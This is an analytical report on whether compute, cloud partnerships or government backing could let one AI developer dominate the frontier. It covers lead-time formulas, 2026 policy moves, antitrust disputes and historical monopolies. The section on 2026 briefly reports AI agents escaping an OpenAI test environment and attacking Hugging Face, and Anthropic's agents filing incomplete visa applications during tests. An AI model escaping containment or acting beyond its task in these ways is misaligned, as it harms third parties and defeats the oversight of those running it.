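| Time another company needs to beat a record | Stays at a few months or gets shorter | Gets longer with each generation |
| Distance from first place to third | Shrinks as more companies reach the top | Keeps growing, as it did in the year to August 2026 |
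| Open-weight lag on private tests | Stays the same or shrinks | Grows, especially for the newest abilities |
| Price of a fixed capability | Keeps falling while developers cover their training costs | Stops falling, or rises, after rivals leave |
| Source of the money for training | Several developers pay from their own margins | One or two can, and the rest depend on investors |
| Delay before release | Similar for all developers | Much longer for the leader |

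The source of each developer's funding would be the most useful of these measures to know, because the others can look healthy until the funding stops. If four or five developers could pay for their next frontier models from current revenue, a crash in AI investment would hurt their owners but leave most of the competition in place. If only one could, a crash could leave it with a monopoly even if its rivals' models had scored well.

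## Compute ownership as a source of lasting advantage

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that compute was Anthropic's biggest expense in the first half of 2026. If investors stopped funding a developer, it would soon have to cut back on compute. A company that owned its chips outright would be less exposed to this risk. If it owned most of the world's chips, it might also stay ahead of rivals that could afford chips but couldn't find any to buy. No company is close to owning that much, and a large share is hard to keep while the world's supply triples every year.

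### How extra compute becomes a lead

A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments to find better methods, and run more copies of its models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (including training) and inference (running finished models). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Extra copies could matter more if AI takes over research, because a company can't double its staff of good researchers in a month, but with twice the chips it can run twice as many copies of its best model.

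A compute advantage can be converted into time. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose the leader has k times as much as its rival, and the rival's effective compute grows g-fold a year. The rival reaches the leader's present level after t years, where g^t = k, so

t = ln k / ln g

The compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though data on closed models has been scarce since early 2025. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, g is about 15. The last column shows a hypothetical case of much slower progress.

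| Leader's compute advantage | Lead if g = 15 | Lead if g = 5 | Lead if g = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 7 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 17 months | 40 months |

When progress is slow, the same advantage in chips gives the leader a longer lead in time but not a larger lead in capability. As in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the extra months help only if attacks don't slow down in proportion.

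The formula assumes that both developers have equally good algorithms, use the same fraction of their chips to build models, and gain equally from more effective compute. It also assumes that the rival's supply keeps growing at the same rate however much the leader buys. A developer that always has twice its rival's compute stays three months ahead when g is 15, and its lead grows only if that ratio grows.

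Companies use different fractions of their compute to build models. At Anthropic, at least 66% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In December 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's total compute. If Anthropic's fraction was the same then, and OpenAI's was a half, OpenAI had only about 1.1 times Anthropic's compute for building models. At g = 15, that cuts OpenAI's expected lead from seven weeks to two.

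The next table compares the leads expected from the formula with the actual leads, based on capability scores from August 2026. Compute is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. The expected leads are calculated from total compute with g = 15, and the actual leads by treating 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index as a year of progress.

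| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (90% range) | OpenAI's expected lead | OpenAI's actual lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Under 1 month | 6 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Under 2 months | None; 3 weeks behind |
| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 2 to 3 months | 6 months |
| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4 to 5 months | 7 months |

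The developer with the least compute of the five also had the lowest score, but otherwise compute and scores match poorly. Anthropic had the best model with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. DeepMind had nearly as much compute as OpenAI and was six months behind, although its best model was already half a year old. Moonshot came third in August, even though Epoch AI thinks the five developers in the table probably had more compute than any other developer in the world. At today's ratios, differences in methods and release dates can easily outweigh differences in compute, but a tenfold advantage would be harder to overcome.

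### When a share of compute grows

A firm's lead over the whole field can keep growing through compute only if its share of the world's compute keeps rising. Suppose a firm owns C of the world's T units, and buys n of the N units that come on the market this year. Its share rises if

(C + n) / (T + N) > C / T

which simplifies to

n / N > C / T

A firm's share of the world's compute grows only if its share of new purchases exceeds the share it already has. If a firm owns 40% of the world's compute and buys 30% of the new chips in a year when the total triples, its share falls to 33%, even if it is the largest buyer.

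When the world's stock of AI compute grows fast, a company's existing chips soon become a much smaller share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, a company that owned every AI chip on Earth and then stopped buying would have less than 4% of the total three years later. If the stock grew by 10% a year, the company would still have 75%. Slow growth therefore protects an owner's share, but only until its chips wear out or become obsolete. Google estimates that its servers and networking equipment have a useful life of about six years.

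In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. To keep that pace, they would have to acquire 30% of the compute added worldwide in the first year and 40% in the second.

| Year | Share of new compute they need | Their share of all compute at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
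| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 84% |

A sixth year at this pace would take more chips than the world produced. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and expects the leading developers to slow down, come to dominate the industry, or both. Even if they came to dominate it, the industry would still have two leading developers.

The condition is equivalent to n/C > N/T, which means that a firm must buy more chips for each one it already has than the industry does on average. Owning a lot of compute helps with this only if chips earn more in a large fleet than in a small one, or if the owner gets better prices or cheaper loans. Anthropic, for example, had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's compute was probably growing faster because its revenue and funding were catching up.

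### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of its holdings were TPUs, chips it designed itself (*Who owns the world’s compute?*).

These companies' capital spending suggests where the next chips will go. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their forecasts for 2026 as of October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total of $720–740 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI, and no company accounts for more than a third of it.

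Google's share of the world's compute is probably not rising. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Google's spending of about $200 billion would be about a fifth of that, which is less than the quarter of the world's compute it already has. Its own chips may give it more computing power per dollar, which would weaken this conclusion.

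SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is trying to catch up with much larger owners of compute. It plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. That is more than any of the other four owners expected to spend in 2026. xAI used only about 4% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even half the planned spending could raise its share.

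The companies that use compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. The five developers in the earlier table probably used less than half of the world's compute. The rest went to other developers and to uses such as open-weight models and advertising systems.

Chip design is more concentrated than either. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, but its customers are fairly diverse, as Epoch AI notes. A chip monopoly doesn't lead to a monopoly in models as long as the chip maker sells to everyone who can pay. Competing developers would all pay its high prices, but each would still have its own models and customers. The chip maker could pick a winner by refusing to supply the others, but it would then depend on a single customer.

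Google has the strongest position across all three levels, since it designs chips, owns more compute than anyone and develops frontier models. About half of the compute it uses for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind has to share the rest with search, advertising and other products. If Google had given DeepMind all of the roughly four million H100-equivalents it was running at the end of 2025, DeepMind's compute would have grown about 2.5 times. At g = 15, that is worth about four months. It would also have slowed Anthropic and other customers by taking away the chips they rent from Google. But the gain would have happened only once, and Google would have had to close a cloud business whose revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

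### Cloud owners and their developers

Developers that rent compute often rent it from one of their shareholders. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the companies in three such partnerships to provide information about them. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. By the time of the report, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, respectively.

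The cloud owners received equity and a share of revenue. In return, the developers got money and discounted compute, but they had to spend much of the investment on the cloud owner's servers. If a cloud owner invests $4 billion and the developer has to spend $3 billion of it on those servers, most of the money comes back to the owner as sales.

FTC staff identified several ways these terms could reduce competition. Spending commitments, exclusivity clauses and models built around one cloud owner's hardware make it expensive for a developer to change clouds. The cloud owner may see the developer's technology, finances and customer data while building competing products. It also has a reason to limit the compute it sells to other developers. The report draws no conclusion about whether any of this broke the law or harmed competition, and its evidence from the companies ends in September 2024.

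Exclusivity has weakened since then. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, would no longer be exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner. Amazon, already an investor in Anthropic, had agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Index.vn.

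Anthropic has spread its compute purchases more widely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, lists $895.4 billion in commitments for compute and chips through 2045. These include $121.3 billion with Google, $120.5 billion with SpaceX, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, along with deals with smaller cloud companies. Four of its largest suppliers also build AI models or own a company that does.

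Anthropic has so many suppliers that no single cloud owner can easily shut it down, but it has traded dependence on one owner for an enormous fixed bill. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company largely can't cancel its commitments, while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026.

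A developer that falls behind on such payments could end up owned by its suppliers. Anthropic can pay part of its lease costs by giving the chip maker Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, and Broadcom may then be able to convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. If Broadcom converted all $42 billion, it would receive shares worth about $49 billion. Anthropic would give up more of its equity when its business was already doing badly.

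*Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) argues that cross-holdings like these make the industry look competitive while allowing it to consolidate. An owner with equal stakes in two equally profitable developers gains nothing when one takes customers from the other, but loses if they start a price war. Amazon could soon be in roughly that position. Microsoft still owns about 27% of OpenAI, and during the November 2023 crisis its executives took part in discussions about who should sit on OpenAI's board.

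The same ties give each owner a reason to keep its developer in business. Sharma quotes an email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, explained why the company should invest in OpenAI despite his doubts about its research: "my worst case scenario is having them ditch Azure for AWS". Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and AWS is Amazon's. At least one cloud owner in the FTC study saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, its backers would lose a large customer as well as the value of their shares.

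Competition among cloud owners therefore helps to preserve competition among developers. It doesn't protect every developer, because a cloud owner can survive with one strong developer as a customer and may stop supporting a weak one. The ties between cloud owners and developers also favour established developers over newcomers, who have no backer with spare chips. These ties are more likely to produce a few developers with powerful shareholders than a single developer that controls the supply of compute.

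### Could one buyer take most of the supply?

A rich enough company could try to buy most of the new chips. Suppose it owns 25% of the world's compute and wants 60% within a year, while the total triples. It would have to buy about 78% of all new compute. With worldwide AI spending at a trillion dollars a year, this would cost roughly $780 billion, or three and a half times what Amazon expects to spend in 2026. This estimate doesn't include the price increases that such a large order would cause.

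Hoarding chips is most dangerous when it stops rivals from getting new ones. If the company went from 2.5 times the compute of its nearest rival to six times, its lead would grow from four months to eight, assuming the rival's effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15). If the rival could get no new chips and improved only through better algorithms, its effective compute would grow threefold a year, and the same sixfold advantage would give the company a lead of about 20 months.

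A leader may also be willing to pay more for chips than a rival would. Suppose a monopoly would earn $60 billion a year, but two competing firms would cut prices and earn only $20 billion each. The leader would lose $40 billion if the rival entered, so it could pay up to that amount to keep chips away from a rival that would gain only $20 billion. But if three possible rivals each needed separate chips, the leader would have to outbid all of them, which would cost more than the $60 billion a monopoly earns. It would also have to pay this every year, and the chip makers could raise their prices once they understood what it was doing.

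Suppliers have good reasons to avoid depending on one customer. A buyer that took most of a chip maker's output could demand discounts or design its own chips, as Google has done. Some suppliers also take financial risks to help their customers buy. In October 2026, banks and investors agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will cover the difference. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe about $16 billion. An analyst quoted by UA.News thought that Broadcom needed such deals to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers.

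During shortages, though, large customers have done better than small ones. One cloud owner told the FTC in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. Another document described startups that needed chips for short periods but couldn't get them. This allocation protects the largest developers as a group and makes it harder for new ones to join them.

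So far, a developer with spare chips has preferred to rent them out. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was equivalent to about half of the compute xAI had used the previous December. The deal helped a stronger competitor, but xAI's own models apparently weren't worth enough to justify keeping the chips. Renting lets a leading developer add compute faster than it could by building data centres, but followers with enough money can do the same.

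Chips also need electricity and a data center to house them. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and aimed to double it in 2027, according to people who spoke to The Indian Express. It has become willing to use sites as small as 50 megawatts, though it would need 70 of them to add another 3.5 gigawatts. One of its builders in New York State had to compete with a football stadium project for electricians. In September, Anthropic bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators for about $3.4 billion, the *Financial Times* reported (CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*). Even Microsoft, which has far more money, cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

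Even the largest owners are running short of money. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in. Over the previous twelve months, those three and Microsoft together generated $62 billion of free cash flow, 70% less than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. They can still borrow or sell shares, but none could fund a $780 billion purchase from its own cash flow.

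Many of these limits would weaken in a slump. Chips, sites and electricians would be easier to find, and suppliers that had lost other customers would be less selective about buyers. Broadcom would owe the most on its guarantee when used chips were worth the least. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the third quarter, at $18.6 billion, and a company in that position could buy cheaply while others were selling. It would have to use the chips profitably in a weak market, but the world's stock of compute would be growing slowly, so competitors' purchases would take much longer to dilute its share.

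## Government backing for a single developer

A government could probably help one developer more with its legal powers, which no company can buy, than with money. It can make rivals merge, decide who may train a model, exempt companies from competition law and block exports to foreign competitors. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US GDP, or about $100 billion in today's economy, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each expect to invest more than that in 2026, so a public project of that size would spend less than any of them.

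### Who gains from each kind of support

Merging the developers is the only measure that leaves a single one by itself. The others usually protect a group.

| Measure | Who gains | When it would leave one developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging or nationalising projects | The state, and whoever runs the merged project | At once, within that state's borders |
| Contracts, loans or compute on favourable terms | The firms that receive them | If one firm gets nearly all the support and its rivals can't afford another model without it |
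| Rules with high fixed costs | Every firm large enough to comply | If only one firm can afford to comply, or only one gets approval |
| Exemptions from competition law | The firms that take part, so at least two | If the exemption also lets them merge |
| Export controls | Every developer in the exporting country | If that country has only one developer |

Government contracts can decide which developers survive when money is short. Suppose two developers each need $40 billion for their next model and each has $35 billion. Contracts yielding $10 billion in profit would let both fund their models if split equally, but only one if it won everything. Governments often divide contracts because they don't want to depend on one supplier. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These amounts are far too small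 to determine which developers can stay at the frontier.

The government could also own shares in several firms. In June 2026, President Trump said the federal government might take equity stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). A government with shares in all three would have little financial reason to help one ruin the others.

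Safety rules can shut out small firms because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a firm's size. If audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. But another company with $30 billion in revenue can pay almost as easily as the largest. Legislators can also spare small firms these costs. Tam notes in *United States*, a summary of American AI safety law, that California's act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

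Export controls help all of a country's developers, so they don't put one ahead of its domestic rivals. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, although it has changed the rules several times. Suppose American and Chinese developers start with equal effective compute, and the Americans' grows 15-fold a year. If controls halve the factor by which Chinese developers' hardware grows each year, their effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. After two years, the Americans have four times as much, a lead of about six months at their own rate of growth.

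So far, the controls haven't kept China away from the frontier. In August 2026, after almost four years of restrictions, Moonshot's best model was third on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Google's, Meta's and xAI's. Chinese developers might have done even better without the controls. The controls would do most to help a single developer win if domestic developers also merged into one project, because they would then protect that project from its remaining rivals.

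### The case for one national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI here means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. He expected alarming demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems, to convince officials, much as experimental results convinced sceptical physicists that an atomic bomb was possible. He thought the government would start late, as it did with the bomb. Albert Einstein's warning in 1939 led at first to little more than a $6,000 grant for Enrico Fermi's research, and the full-scale bomb project did not begin until December 1941.

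Aschenbrenner imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI labs. He didn't think the government would necessarily take ownership of the companies. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

He called this mainly a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option. He gave four reasons:

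- Security: a private company probably can't protect its algorithms and trained models from a determined Chinese intelligence service. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of data centres.
- Command: a chief executive shouldn't control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance arrangements failed when first tested.
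- Safety: competing labs may rush through the most dangerous period. A single project with a comfortable lead could use some of it to solve safety problems.
- Foreign policy: a national project could pool Western chips and researchers, stay ahead of authoritarian states and enforce limits on the spread of superintelligence.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also makes the security argument, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. It notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

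Much of Aschenbrenner's case depends on an intelligence explosion. He conceded that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly, and his comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for a company whose models improve a little each year. His argument about security is the strongest one if progress is gradual. Someone who stole a copy of the leading model would then stay level with the leader for perhaps years, instead of the few months that rapid progress would allow.

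Even if his forecast is right, it doesn't describe a company becoming permanently dominant. The government would be in command, and he expected the companies to return to private, competitive civilian work once the danger had passed. His precedent was Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

### Would merging help?

The research organisation Forethought examined the same proposal in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it warned against being confident either way.

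A merger would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulators could restrain several projects without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals have reason to expose each other's faults and to appear more responsible than one another.

The effect on the race with China depends on how much a merger speeds up the American side. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents of compute in December 2025, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. At the 15-fold annual growth rate, pooling that compute would put the merged project five to six months ahead of where OpenAI would be alone. Forethought expects bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas to offset some of this gain. If these problems cut the project's growth from 15-fold to tenfold a year,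 then after about three years it would fall behind where OpenAI would have been alone.

Merging the American developers into one project would also make a Chinese developer their nearest rival. In August 2026, Anthropic was about three weeks of progress ahead of OpenAI and about four and a half months ahead of Moonshot. With the gain from pooled compute, the merged project might be about ten months ahead of anyone else, which is long enough to matter in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. A merger would therefore widen the gap between first and second place more than any other measure in the table, and the state would control the leading project.

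Forethought thinks that merging the American labs into one project might prompt China to centralise its own AI development, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. China might also try harder to steal the American project's models, or try to cut off the supply of chips by blockading Taiwan. If the American government had merged the labs to beat China, it might find it politically harder to pause at a dangerous moment, even with a larger lead.

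A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help protecting them, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought doesn't see why the government couldn't secure several projects. It concludes that merging projects is more likely to stop weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

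It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any lab has now, and no Western competitor would be able to judge its claims or expose misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so outsiders would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the president than any one of several labs could be. Forethought worries that these conditions would make a coup easier, partly because fewer outside experts could discover that someone had secretly made an AI loyal to themselves.

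Whether a government-backed project becomes dominant depends partly on its design. It could limit itself to the first stage of training and to safety tests, then let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought worries that a government could later drop this arrangement, whereas companies that compete to survive don't need an official's permission to keep selling. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government takes direct control and proposes seven safety features for that case. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought also explored a project shared between governments, which could further check the power of any one of them. It doesn't plan to continue most of that work.

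Forethought also disputes Aschenbrenner's view that a government project is inevitable. A government can get what it needs for national security from contracts with several firms. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If one lab began to build a large lead, the government could make it sell rivals any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. If effective compute grew 15-fold each year, that rule would limit the lead to about ten months. If it only doubled each year, the lead could exceed three years, so a government would need a stricter ratio when progress is slow.

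### What Washington did in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*). This was something close to the demonstrations that Aschenbrenner had expected. Instead of merging the labs, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

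According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The government didn't appoint an auditor, so each company can choose its own, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). If Congress later turned those standards into law, newcomers would have to follow rules that their largest competitors had written. Such a law would protect five competing developers and their main chip supplier as a group.

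In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force was to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Its three vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, one of the two federal competition authorities. The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

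Clayton has acted more like a regulator than a backer of any one developer. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, he said the government had told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. He wants developers to report such incidents, perhaps under a legal requirement (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). In November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI, and neither that task force nor Clayton's has a mandate to choose a national champion.

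### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September that frontier developers slow down together so that safety research could catch up. This would be legally risky in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreed slowdown as such a restriction. Exceptions for joint research give only partial protection.

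Amodei therefore asked for a waiver, which PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes as narrow. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the industry needn't wait for an exemption to start work on safety. Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the part of SpaceX that was xAI) and Google over the alleged agreement. They accept that AI should slow down for safety but object to companies arranging it privately (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). They built their complaint from the executives' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

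Officials from both parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports all three views and suggests a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks as a template. That policy lets competitors exchange technical warnings, but it doesn't clearly cover agreements about when to release a model or how fast to develop one.

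Lawyers also disagree about how a slowdown affects output. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the division, warned that an agreement to hold back safety measures could expose the labs to accusations of manipulating quality, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. The European Commission fined car makers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to reduce emissions more than the law required. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports both opinions, along with an accusation by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, that Anthropic and OpenAI are a duopoly trying to form a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a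 ruse".

If the critics are right about the motive, the result would still be a cartel with several members, and developers outside it could catch up. If the American labs had halved their pace in August while Moonshot kept to the old pace, Moonshot would have closed its gap of four and a half months in about nine months. A slowdown therefore needs either Chinese participation or stricter controls on China. Amodei's essay proposed slowing China's progress and widening the American lead.

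By 30 November, when Amodei and OpenAI's leaders asked for binding rules, Congress had passed nothing. Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help develop the next, and that the government have the power to block training or release (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). A wait that applied equally to every developer would not change their order. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted a shared limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which labs could pass only after proving their safeguards. If the leader had to wait six months at such a limit, a rival four months behind would catch up. But a safety rule would be most likely to create a monopoly if a regulator approved one lab first, because that lab would have the market above the limit to itself until another qualified.

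Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would use regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs but companies making small custom models could not. Microsoft's head of AI also called for regulation that week, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact. Support for rules from several large companies is consistent with Sacks's charge that such companies would benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to leave only one of them.

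### Investigations and remedies

Competition authorities are mostly looking at the companies that supply AI developers. The FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is abusing its control of processor designs, and the Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face. Regulators worry that Nvidia could steer developers on the platform towards its own chips. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) adds that European regulators are also examining the deal, although Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million is below the usual threshold for an EU merger review. The European Court of Justice was due to rule in December on whether the EU could review an earlier Nvidia purchase that also fell below the threshold.

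These inquiries could keep a supplier from choosing the winner among developers. They are less useful against a developer that becomes dominant by building better models, which competition law generally allows. Courts have also become reluctant to break up technology companies. In September 2026, a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised parts of online advertising refused to make it sell its ad exchange. She instead ordered Google to work with competing systems and let publishers export their data, under six years of supervision (The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026)). Similar orders against a dominant AI developer might make it easier for customers to leave, but they would not break up the company.

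American policy in 2026 therefore supported several large developers without singling one out. A financial crash could change this faster than a security scare. In March 2008, the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy its failing rival Bear Stearns because the Fed feared the consequences of a collapse. A government that depended on a bankrupt AI developer might arrange a similar sale, which could unintentionally make the market more concentrated.

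### Four years of atomic monopoly

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had the strongest kind of state backing. The United States government paid for everything, kept the work secret and even tried to control the supply of uranium, setting up the Combined Development Trust with Britain in 1944 to buy it around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

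The Soviet Union was beyond the reach of American law and was willing to devote almost any resources to building a bomb. The attack on Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb would work, which had been the most important scientific question. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of it. The attempt to corner uranium failed because the Soviet Union found ore in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it occupied. The monopoly also did not give the United States unlimited power while it lasted, since the country had only about 13 bombs in 1947.

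No company gained a monopoly from the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium, for a fee of one dollar, and other contractors enriched the uranium. The government owned the plants and the weapons. A national AI project on this model would bring the state closer to world-level power and might leave no dominant firm.

### Seventy years of Bell

The US telephone monopoly grew out of the dominance of a private company, AT&T, the parent of the Bell System. After the Bell patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they operated nearly half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of them until the government threatened to sue. In 1913, AT&T agreed to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independents to its long-distance lines and seek approval before buying competitors.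 In 1921, Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if regulators approved them, and AT&T resumed buying. By the 1930s, it had about four-fifths of the country's telephones.

Bell's regulated monopoly lasted because it suited both the regulators and the company. Regulators set prices that covered Bell's costs and allowed a reasonable profit, and Bell extended service across the country. A competitor would have had to run a second set of wires to the same houses, and no foreign telephone company could offer Americans an alternative. For decades, Bell could also forbid customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its network.

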